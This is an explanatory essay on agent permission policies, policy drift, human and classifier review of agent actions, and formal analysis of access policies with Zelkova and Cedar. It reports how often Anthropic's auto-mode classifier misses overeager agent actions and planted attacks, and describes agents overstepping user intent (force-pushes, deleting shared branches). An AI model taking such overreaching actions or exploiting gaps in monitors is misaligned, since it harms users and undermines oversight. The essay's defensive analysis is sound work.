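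The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows an agent to run every command that starts with `python`. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in a programming language. Because the agent writes those instructions, the rule lets it do anything a Python script can do, including deleting files, sending data over the internet or starting any other program on the machine. A user who has approved Python but wants a prompt before each deletion won't get one if the agent deletes the files from a script.

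A rule that allows a tool by name doesn't limit the tool's effects, which are what the user cares about. Someone who writes such a rule probably wants something specific, such as letting the agent run the project's tests without asking each time. A rule that allows only one named test script looks much narrower, but it gives little protection if the agent can also edit that script. In all these cases, the agent can do whatever the operating system lets the user's account do, which on a developer's own computer may include reading stored passwords and tokens.

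Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to present users' rules as too broad. The argument about interpreters doesn't depend on the figures, though. Anthropic's new mode also ignores any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, but the rule stays in the settings file and takes effect again when the user switches to another mode.

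### When tight rules widen access

The asymmetry argument depends on people asking for more access when they are refused, but people who can switch off the check don't need to ask. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. At Gusto, which adopted the automated check, "permission fatigue" had been pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

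Here the written policy is too narrow, and the enforced policy ends up wider than if the company had written a looser one. The company would look strict to anyone who counted only the permissions in the written policy. Some of those sessions may be reasonable, such as those on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. But a company that responds to excess permissions by requiring approval for everything may get more of this behaviour, especially since people approve nearly all the prompts they see.

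Companies can prevent users from changing the permission mode themselves. Claude Code, for example, lets administrators set the mode for a whole organization. Engineers who want more access then have to complain again, and an administrator has to decide how much to grant.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme in which an agent's extra permissions expire if nobody acts. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner has set. Each loan uses up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions use up more of it. For example, the right to change something might use up three times as much as the right to read it, and the right to administer it nine times as much.

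The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a dangerous combination of properties, such as exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out. It is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the agent has already had during the session or is requesting. With one of the three properties, the price rises by half, and with two, it triples. The system refuses any request that would complete the set.

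The time limit most directly addresses the asymmetry. An ordinary excess permission lasts until someone notices and removes it, whereas a borrowed one expires unless the agent asks for it again. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether this works in practice. If the loans are too short or the budget is too small, the owner will keep getting requests for more and will have the same reason as before to approve something broad.

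## Policy drift

A permission can match an organization's intent on the day someone grants it and stop matching later, even if nobody touches it. Policy drift is a gap between the enforced policy and the current intent that opens over time without anyone deciding on it. Two other faults can leave a system in exactly the same state. Suppose a company finds that its agent can refund $500 without a manager, when the limit should be $200:

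| Fault | Limit intended in January | Limit intended now | Limit in the policy file | Limit the gateway applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | $200 | $200 | $500 | $500 |
| Configuration drift | $200 | $200 | $200 | $500 |
| Policy drift | $500 | $200 | $500 | $500 |

Software can find configuration drift by comparing the declared settings with the deployed ones. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* describes this comparison in CloudFormation, a service that sets up cloud resources from a template. A resource has drifted if any of its actual settings differ from the template's, but CloudFormation ignores settings that the template leaves at their defaults. People cause these differences by accident, or on purpose when they have to fix something quickly. In the other two rows, the comparison would find nothing, because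 the file and the gateway match. According to NHIMG's industry glossary, vendors use these terms inconsistently, so a company that buys "drift detection" may get only this comparison.

### How a sound policy goes out of date

The simplest cause is that the organization changes its rules. In the third row, the company lowered its limit after a run of fraud and updated the handbook, but nobody updated the policy. Kern, Baumer and colleagues interviewed IAM specialists at five companies for *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*. The specialists most often cited reorganizations, such as a merger of two departments or the purchase of another firm, as the reason they had to revise access.

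Staff changes can make a policy wrong without altering its text, because the policy relies on records of who does what. If the staff database still lists someone in their old department, they keep their old access. Roles can also remain after everyone who held them has left. At a large financial company, Kern and colleagues found that 590 of 2,385 business roles lacked employees, permissions or both, and the company confirmed the number. A role with permissions and no members does no harm until someone assigns it to a new employee or agent because its name sounds right.

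Temporary exceptions can stay in place after they are no longer needed. People who change departments often keep doing some of their old work for a while, so one of the companies lets them keep their old access during a transition period. This is sensible, but someone has to remember to remove the access afterwards. All five companies put uninterrupted business first, and their IAM teams would often rather tolerate excess permissions than stop someone from working.

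A permission can also widen because the thing it refers to changes. For over a decade, Google told developers that its API keys, codes that identify a website to services such as Google Maps, were not secret, so developers put them in public web pages. The same keys later began to work for Gemini, Google's AI service. Leon scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 old keys that now gave access to Gemini (*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*). With one of them, a stranger could read uploaded files and run up charges. Willison (2026) stresses that the key was harmless when the developer published it and became dangerous only after someone enabled Gemini.

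### The test application in the Midnight Blizzard intrusion

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that intruders had read the email of some staff, including senior leaders (Microsoft, 2024). The US and UK governments attribute the group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023, the group began guessing passwords and got into an account in an old test tenant. A tenant is an organization's separate directory of accounts and applications in Microsoft's cloud.

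According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), a test account was valuable to the attackers because it led them to an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They used that application to give their own applications a role that allows access to mailboxes.

Microsoft doesn't explain in either account when or why anyone gave the test application access to the corporate environment. Somebody presumably had a reason, and the permission outlasted the test. But if no test ever needed that much access, the permission was excessive from the start, and drift explains only why nobody removed it.

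The account's lack of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, is a clearer case of drift. Microsoft wrote that its mandatory policies would ensure this protection "if the same team were to deploy the legacy tenant today". The company had raised its standard but had not applied it to the old tenant. After the intrusion, Microsoft promised to apply current standards to its old systems immediately, even where this disrupted existing business processes. This suggests that it had left them alone partly for fear of disruption.

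Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) reports that the company had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants by September 2024. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put the number of unused applications removed at 1.4 million. The counts don't show how many of the applications had high permissions, so most may have had little access.

### Tools that gain functions under an old approval

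An agent's tool can change every few days while keeping the same name. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools on a server. After a user approves a tool, the approval usually carries over when the server's developer releases a new version.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of `execute_command`, a tool on the Desktop Commander server. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, which sets the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update passed the usual compatibility test, but a policy that recognizes dangerous commands in one shell's syntax may miss them in another's.

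Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 580 changes to a tool's inputs that kept all old calls valid, and 412 of these allowed inputs the previous version would have rejected. Many were minor, such as a new way to page through results. At least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs.

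They also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools for problems. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to approve a tool again when its inputs widened. Claude Code's permission rules, for example, match tools by name, so the broad allow rules that users are adding would presumably still apply after a tool changes.

The study shows that this happens, but not how often. Its servers were not a random sample, and two of them accounted for 62 of the 84 changes that an automatic labeller first flagged as affecting authority. The study demonstrated attacks with a scripted program instead of a live model.

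*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covered far more servers in less depth. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry, 40.6% had changed but kept the same identifier. The most common change was only a reworded description. More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these were routine migrations, but an installed client can't distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry doesn't record versions of the tools themselves, so a census like this can't detect a case like Desktop Commander.

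Checking a tool call's inputs would not catch every change either. If a call to GitHub's MCP server creates a repository without specifying whether it is private, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) had a model form such a call under version 1.4, then rolled the servers back before it ran. The unchanged call now requested a public repository, but a policy that examined only the call would have treated the two cases alike. Checking version numbers would also miss some changes. *ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools whose responses changed over several weeks while every recorded server version stayed the same.

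### A new model under the same instructions

A policy engine at the gateway applies the same rules whichever model makes the call. But changing the model can affect how an agent follows rules that exist only as instructions, and can expose gaps in the formal policy that the old model's judgment happened to cover. For example, if an agent's instructions tell it to ask before deleting customer records, one model may also ask before deleting their backups, while a more literal one may delete them without asking. The enforced policy allowed the deletion all along, but the company finds out only after switching to the more literal model.

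Model developers warn that new models may interpret existing instructions differently. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which says that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred". Huryn (2026), in *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7*, quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that the model "will not silently generalize". According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 delegates work to other agents more readily than earlier models did, which could matter to a company whose rules assume that one agent does the whole job. However, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes the model as working well with existing prompts for its predecessor. All of this is advice to customers, without measurements of how often rules fail.

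*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did measure rule-following, by giving three models the same persona, memories and rules, then pressing them to break the rules in scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Across 5,760 runs, swapping one model for another changed compliance significantly for some pairs and not for others. Every model had produced a commitment to comply beforehand, so an operator learns little by asking a new model whether it will follow the policy. However, the three models came from different developers, so a company that moves to the next version of the same model might see a smaller change.

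A routine model upgrade can improve average performance and still break particular cases. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite graded search results better than version 3.1 overall, but it misgraded 5.7% of those that version 3.1 had graded correctly. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports that one upgrade of a commercial model lowered its instruction-following score by 3.9 percentage points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under loose scoring. None of these studies tested whether an agent still follows its organization's access rules after a routine upgrade, which is the case most companies face.

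*Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change control doesn't catch a provider's new model release, because the change is made outside the organization. The paper proposes suspending the agent after an upgrade until it passes its tests again. This would interrupt work at a time the provider chooses, since providers retire old models on their own schedules.

### Expiry dates and recertification

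An expiry date is the most direct remedy for forgotten access. Microsoft now enforces strict lifetimes on new test tenants. But the right date is hard to choose in advance. A permission for a yearly task may lapse a week before the task is due, and after that happens once, an administrator has a reason to choose a distant date or renew automatically.

An expiry date also doesn't protect against changes that happen before it. Among the servers in Kraishan's census that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. And expiry is safe only for permit policies, because when a forbid policy expires, the agent's access widens and its users have no reason to complain.

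Recertification requires the person responsible for a permission to confirm periodically that it is still needed. Many regulations and security standards require such reviews, often once a year. Some specialists Kern and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers regard the reviews as "penalty work", and in the worst case reviewers confirm everything without checking. Even a diligent reviewer may be unable to judge a permission with a number for a name and no description. A gap that opens the day after a review can also last until the next one. Microsoft concluded from its own clean-up that security foundations last only when "continuously validated, not periodically audited".

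A company can instead require new approval whenever something relevant changes. Ameur and colleagues propose a rule that requires it only if a tool's new version might accept something the approved version did not. On their sample, this rule would have triggered 645 approval requests in 21 months, compared with 1,197 if every change to a tool's inputs had triggered one. They worry that people would rubber-stamp even 645 requests. The rule also can't detect changes in a tool's behavior when its inputs stay the same.

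### Log-only trials

A company that wants to tighten an old policy can first run the new version in log-only mode and look at what it would have denied. This catches cases where the new version lacks a permission that agents use every day. But a four-week trial in March doesn't show whether the new version would block work on the annual accounts in December. It also doesn't show whether an agent would look for a way around a refusal, because the agent never receives one.

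The trial can itself become a temporary exception that is never removed. If the company switches the whole engine to log-only mode, the old rules also stop blocking actions, and everything appears to work while the engine stays in that mode.

### Policies derived from usage logs

Another approach is to infer the policy from what people and agents have done. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) defines policy mining as finding the smallest set of rules that permits exactly the accesses in a given record. If that record is a usage log, the resulting policy permits every logged access and no others.

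Here is an invented 90-day log for an agent that handles customer orders:

| Action | Times in the log | Should the agent be allowed? | Policy derived from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 41,200 | yes | allow |
| Refund up to $200 | 3,150 | yes | allow |
| Email the customer list to a private address | 6 | no | allow |
| Freeze a hijacked account | 4 | yes | allow |
| Stop shipments of a recalled product | 0 | yes | deny |
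| Delete a customer's account | 0 | no | deny |

The derived policy matches every entry in the log but is wrong about two of the six actions. It permits the emails because someone misused the agent in the past. It also blocks the agent from stopping shipments, and the company would discover this error during a recall.

Ignoring rare actions doesn't fix this. If the company drops every action used fewer than five times, the agent can no longer freeze accounts but can still email the customer list. A cutoff of ten removes both permissions. Any cutoff that blocks the emails also blocks the freezes, because the emergency freezes were rarer than the improper emails.

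A longer log is of limited help. If recalls come at random, once every two years on average, the chance that a log of *t* days includes at least one is 1 − e<sup>−t/730</sup>, or about 12% for 90 days and 39% for a full year. The longer log would also contain more old misuse and more actions from before the company changed its rules. A year of refunds might include hundreds between $200 and $500, all legitimate at the time, and a policy derived from them would restore the old limit.

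Mining also has practical limits. The financial company that Kern and colleagues studied had no access logs available for mining. When More and Sural had Gemini and ChatGPT models mine generated data, accuracy fell as the number of users and resources grew.

Logs are more useful for deciding what to ask about. In the example, the first two rows need little discussion, and someone who knows the business could settle the other four in a few minutes. That person would still have to think of any necessary action missing from both the log and the list.

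## What human reviewers catch

Every remedy for these errors depends at some point on a person looking at something and deciding whether it is right. That person may be looking at any of three things:

| What the person reviews | Example | What the decision covers | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy text before it takes effect | A new refund policy | Every future request that matches it | What the text will allow once it combines with the other policies |
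| A list of existing permissions | A manager's yearly list of who can open what | Access that people and agents already have | What each permission does and whether its holder still needs it |
| A single action | "Run this command?" | One command, once | What the command will do here and now |

Permission prompts often include a "don't ask again" option, which approves a policy for future actions as well as the current action. Suppose a coding agent asks to run `python run_tests.py`. The user sees that the command is harmless and clicks "don't ask again". If the click saves a rule allowing all Python commands, the user has approved a policy without reading it, after reviewing only one command. The rule stays in a settings file that the user may never open again. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked this option for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses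 permission checks.

### Reading rules that conflict

Even the person writing a policy can find it hard to work out what the text allows. In one experiment on Windows file permissions, participants carried out tasks with either the ordinary Windows interface or a grid that let them change the resulting access directly. The researchers also varied how the system settled conflicts between rules, such as when one rule lets a group open a file and another bars a member of that group. Participants did better when the method automatically picked the rule they intended.

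A reviewer probably faces the same difficulty. Someone used to firewalls where the first matching rule decides could expect an early permit in a Cedar policy to override a later forbid. In Cedar the forbid overrides the permit, so each line would look right to that reviewer even though they misunderstood what the policy does.

### Managers who certify staff access

Most research on reviewing existing permissions concerns recertification by managers and system owners. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) reports interviews with practitioners about why this is difficult. They described too many permissions, technical complexity, frequent reviews, human error and exceptional cases. Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* puts the number of interviews at 19 and adds a survey of 49 practitioners.

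The team then designed AuthzMap, an interface based on the idea that reviewers need to know a person's job and access history. In a test with 340 participants, reviewers were more efficient with AuthzMap than with two commercial products in five of seven tasks. They were more accurate with it in only one task, and less accurate in another.

Groll (2025) examined a quarterly permission review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make. They approved 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and left the rest undecided.

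The reviewers revoked so little access that they may have missed many excessive permissions. Ten IAM experts interviewed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger et al., 2024) estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. If that were true of this company, its reviewers would have caught about one excessive permission in 18. The comparison is rough, because the experts were guessing about organizations in general, and a company that reviews access every quarter should have fewer excessive permissions left to find.

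Groll and his colleagues also found more direct evidence of mistakes. They trained a simple model on each reviewer's decisions, then had the other reviewers' models vote on whether each approval looked right, giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. Among 36,181 decisions about one large application, this method flagged 33 approvals, and experts from the companies involved confirmed that 30 of them were wrong. They set a strict threshold to keep the number of flags small, so 30 is the minimum number of wrong approvals.

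Four of the flagged approvals were for two employees who had left the company in the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their other permissions for removal. The system administrator who reviewed the remaining four didn't know, and approved them. Reading the list more carefully would not have helped, because it didn't show that the employees had left. In other cases, the reviewer had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

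Baumer and colleagues tested how well reviewers do when they have all the facts. They gave 102 students a page describing the three teams in an imaginary marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of them excessive. The averages imply that a typical student removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions, along with about nine that the staff needed. Of the permissions that remained, 21.6% were excessive.

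Some students saw "accept" already selected for every permission, some saw "reject", and some saw no preselected answer. Preselection saved up to a quarter of the time without significantly changing accuracy. Students who started from "reject" removed more permissions, but some of the extra permissions they removed were needed. Two students left the preselected answer in place for every permission.

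These students caught about three-quarters of the errors, far more than the company's reviewers appear to have caught. They had a clear description of who needed what, and errors were common enough to keep them looking. They also didn't have to worry about annoying colleagues, which is a reason for a company's reviewers, like its administrators, to be generous. Groll, Baumer and two of their co-authors have worked for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the student experiment.

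### One dangerous command in a session

Prompts from agents are harder to review because they arrive while the user is busy with something else. In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of how well people handle them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

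The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands past the classifier in its "auto mode", a language model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
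| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. The testers rejected only 6 of those 116 commands, so using both reviewers would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught these commands at the same rate as the rest, they would have rejected about 17. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

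The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic says that developers can face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, so many users would regularly pass 50.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to other settings. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a test machine broke, so they may have been less careful than an engineer looking at a command that would delete the company's database. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. A reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often either reviewer rejected harmless commands in this study.

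The swapped command may also have favoured the classifier because it was clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's mistake often looks like a reasonable step in the task. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in both numbers. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is less open to that objection because it compares people with other people, not with the classifier.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so people who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

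### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. It also arrives when the user has a reason to stop and think. A command such as `git reset --hard` is hard to judge unless the user knows what it will discard, and another prompt soon follows.

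The 39% figure shows that users are willing to say no when the decision is about something they understand and care about. It isn't a catch rate, because people reject plans when they prefer another design or when the agent has misunderstood the task, and few of those plans would have been dangerous.

Reviewing a whole plan can also help users catch some of the errors they would miss when approving one action at a time. Reading a payroll file and sending an email may each be fine, but a user who sees both in one plan can ask what the email will contain. The agent may still do something the plan left out. A user who approves a plan to "tidy up the repository" may not realize that the agent will delete branches other people are using. Plan review therefore works better if the plan lists every step that the user could not undo, and if the enforcement point blocks any such step that isn't listed.

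### What the classifier misses

The classifier is also a reviewer, and it makes errors too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how it works. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about anything the first stage blocked.

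| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more overeager actions through. Anthropic faced the same pressure as an administrator who handles complaints about refused access.

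With only 52 actions in the set, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

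This is another case of the letter–intent gap, because the model has to guess what "clean up" was supposed to include. The user has an advantage as a reviewer because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an Anthropic employee had refused them in a real session. The set therefore can't be used to estimate how often people catch such actions, since it partly consists of ones they caught, but it is evidence that attentive users sometimes stop actions the classifier would allow.

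Other tests give very different miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the user's goal is clear but the limits of what the agent may touch are not. The classifier missed 81.0% of dangerous actions across 128 scenarios, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. This is partly because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier. Anthropic justifies this by saying that users can review those edits through version control, but an edit to a deployment script could have effects elsewhere before anyone looks at it.

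Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Neither the 7% nor the 81% describes ordinary use, because the testers in both cases chose actions they expected to be difficult. To learn how the classifier would perform on its own agents, a company has to test it on the kinds of mistakes those agents make.

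### Which decisions to leave to people

The evidence favours giving people fewer but more important decisions. Software can screen routine commands, since people who see hundreds of them catch very little. People are more useful where the answer depends on what the organization wants, or where a mistake would be permanent. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure rather than rely on auto mode alone.

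Clicking "don't ask again" is a policy change and deserves the same care as any other. The prompt could show the rule it is about to save, with a few examples of other commands the rule would allow. Similar previews helped the administrators who tried Multiview, and might help users approving an allow rule.

The experts Baumer and colleagues interviewed recommend grouping related decisions in lists of existing permissions. A reviewer could then revoke all of a former employee's permissions in one step, which would have prevented the administrator's four mistakes in Groll's example. Asking reviewers for a written reason before they confirm a risky permission can also slow them down, though one expert recalled a reviewer who typed question marks into every box.

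Companies can also test their own reviewers by adding a few made-up excess permissions to an access review and counting how many the managers approve. The company would know which permissions were wrong, just as the researchers in the tester study knew which command was wrong. Without such a test, a 99% approval rate could mean that the access is in good order or that nobody is reading the list.

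High-risk changes can go to a second person. After the Kiro interruption, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". None of these studies tested a second human reviewer. If two reviewers' mistakes were independent, two people who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25%, and two tired people who each catch 5% would catch about 10%. Requiring a second person to approve every prompt would therefore add little. A colleague who reviews one production change a day, and isn't waiting for it to go through, may do much better.

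It also matters what the peer reviews. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. If a peer approves an engineer's role on Monday and an agent uses that role to delete an environment on Thursday, nobody has reviewed the deletion itself.

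## What automated analysis can prove about a policy

Automated analysis can cover every request a policy could receive, because it treats the policy as a logical formula instead of running requests one by one. By comparison, a human reviewer can think through a handful of requests, and a test suite might try a few thousand. This kind of analysis can provide verification, which means proving that the policy has a stated property. Somebody still has to choose the property, and only validation can establish that it is what the organization meant. In *A billion SMT queries a day*, a talk about the policy checker that AWS runs for its customers, Rungta (2022) warns that "the correctness of the answer depends on asking the right question."

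### Turning a policy into a formula

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) explains AWS's checker, Zelkova, with two policies for a university course's files. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers.

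Zelkova turns each statement in a policy into a condition on the request: who is asking, what they want to do, and to which file. As in Cedar, a matching deny overrides any allow. Both policies here concern only reading, so the action can be left out:

```
X = (who is a student AND file is the exam)
    OR (who is an assistant AND file is the exam or the answers)

Y = (file is in the course folder)
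    AND NOT (who is a student AND file is the answers)
```

Each formula is true for exactly the requests that its policy allows. To find out whether Y allows anything that X doesn't, Zelkova passes the formula "Y AND NOT X" to an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The search goes roughly like this:

1. The solver treats each basic condition, such as "who is a student", as a switch, and looks for a setting of the switches that makes the whole formula true.
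2. It checks whether a single request could produce that setting. No request could make "file is the exam" and "file is the answers" true together, for example.
3. If no request fits, the solver rules out that setting, along with others that fail for the same reason, and tries again.
4. It stops when it has found a request or has shown that none exists.

A search for "Y AND NOT X" can find a stranger reading the answers, which Y allows because its only exception concerns students. The opposite search, "X AND NOT Y", finds nothing, which proves that Y allows everything X does. Whoever wrote Y was probably thinking about students and forgot that "everybody" also includes strangers on the internet.

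Users can state a property as a policy too. Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own network. An administrator writes a boundary policy that allows reading from that network and every other action from anywhere. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy allows anything the boundary doesn't. Without the second permission, the check would also flag uploads, which the property doesn't concern.

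### Speed, scale and timeouts

Wildcards such as `cs240/*` make the general problem very hard, and no known method is fast in every case. Most real policies are easier. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. In 2018, AWS's services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. The billion daily queries in the title of Rungta's talk are queries to solvers. One call to Zelkova can start several solvers, so comparing that figure with the 2018 one doesn't measure growth directly. More recently, Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* put the total for Amazon's automated-reasoning systems at billions of queries a day.

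The slow cases still matter at that scale. If a solver runs out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown", and the service that called it has to handle that result. Amazon's file storage service, S3, has a feature that blocks public access and treats a timeout as if the policy were public. That is the safer choice, but it can lock out legitimate users. Rungta describes a planned upgrade in which the new version of a solver timed out on some questions that the old version had answered. Customers could have lost access to their files without anyone changing a policy. AWS had the cause fixed, but the new version was still slower on many easy questions, so AWS now runs both versions and uses whichever answer comes first.

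### Who states the property?

Most people who write policies can't also write a boundary policy. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* (Backes et al.) found that users had to know which criteria mattered to them and be able to formalize those criteria as queries. AWS has dealt with this partly by having some services check a fixed property on the customer's behalf, such as whether a storage policy grants public access.

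IAM Access Analyzer goes further by producing a list of who has access and leaving a person to judge each entry. Take a policy with three rules:

1. Allow requests from network A or network B.
2. Allow requests from organization 2.
3. Deny requests from network B unless they come from organization 1.

Few readers could tell at a glance who the policy allows access. Access Analyzer's method reduces it to three findings: anyone on network A, anyone from organization 2, and anyone from organization 1 on network B. The second finding is slightly too broad, since rule 3 still blocks organization 2 on network B. AWS accepts that imprecision to keep the findings readable.

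The security engineer no longer has to work out which questions to ask, and only has to recognize access that shouldn't be allowed. These findings cover only access by anyone outside the account or organization that the customer has chosen to trust. They would not include a refund agent inside the account that can also read payroll files.

### Exact answers for Cedar

AWS designed Cedar, the policy language of its agent gateway, so that a solver could analyse it exactly. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that translates Cedar policies into formulas. The translation is sound, so any property the analysis proves holds for every possible request. It is also complete, so if the analysis reports a violation, some possible request violates the property.

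A complete analysis must not raise false alarms about situations that can't occur. Suppose a rule applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar doesn't permit circular membership, so the rule can never apply, but a translation that left out this restriction would let the solver raise a false alarm. Ruling out circular membership among all possible teams would make some questions unanswerable, so the compiler rules it out only among the people and groups that the policy refers to, which is enough for completeness.

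Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average on three small example applications. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced the open-source release of these tools in June 2025, with computer-checked proofs of both guarantees.

The proofs cover a mathematical model of Cedar, not the separate program that makes the decisions. Cutler and colleagues feed random policies and requests to both and compare the results. This and related random testing have exposed nearly two dozen bugs. Verifying the decision program is different from checking a policy, because a correct program will still enforce a bad policy. AWS has verified the engine behind its cloud accounts, which handles a billion calls a second according to *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025).

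### What a change newly allows

Companies rarely have a list of properties to prove, but they usually have an old version of the policy. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) built Margrave, a tool that compares two versions of a policy and shows where their decisions differ. They wanted administrators to be able to see the effect of a change "even in the absence of properties". Margrave used decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver and handled only part of an older policy language, but the same comparison works in Cedar.

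Suppose the company with the $500 refund limit decides that support staff may refund damaged goods up to $1,000 without a manager. An engineer adds one line to the rule about large refunds:

```
  forbid ( /* any caller, the refund tool */ )
  when   { context.input.amount > 500 }
  unless {
    principal.getTag("role") == "manager"
+   || context.input.reason == "damaged"
  };
```

The analysis runs two searches, one for a request that only the new policy allows and one for a request that only the old policy allowed:

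| Does the new policy allow something the old one didn't? | Did the old policy allow something the new one doesn't? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| yes | no | more permissive |
| no | yes | less permissive |
| yes | yes | incomparable |

The second search finds nothing, because the edit only adds an exception to a prohibition. The first search simplifies to "role is support AND amount is over $500 AND reason is damaged". A $50,000 refund by a support agent for a damaged item meets this condition. The old policy denies that refund, but the new one allows it because the engineer forgot the $1,000 cap.

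A shop manager who has never seen Cedar can tell that this request is wrong. To find the same mistake in the policy text, the manager would have to know that `unless` lifts a prohibition, that another policy grants the permission, and that no third policy sets a cap. The request already reflects the combined effect of all the rules, so the manager only has to judge whether the company wants this to happen. The slides of *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* list "prefer examples to proofs" among the tool's principles.

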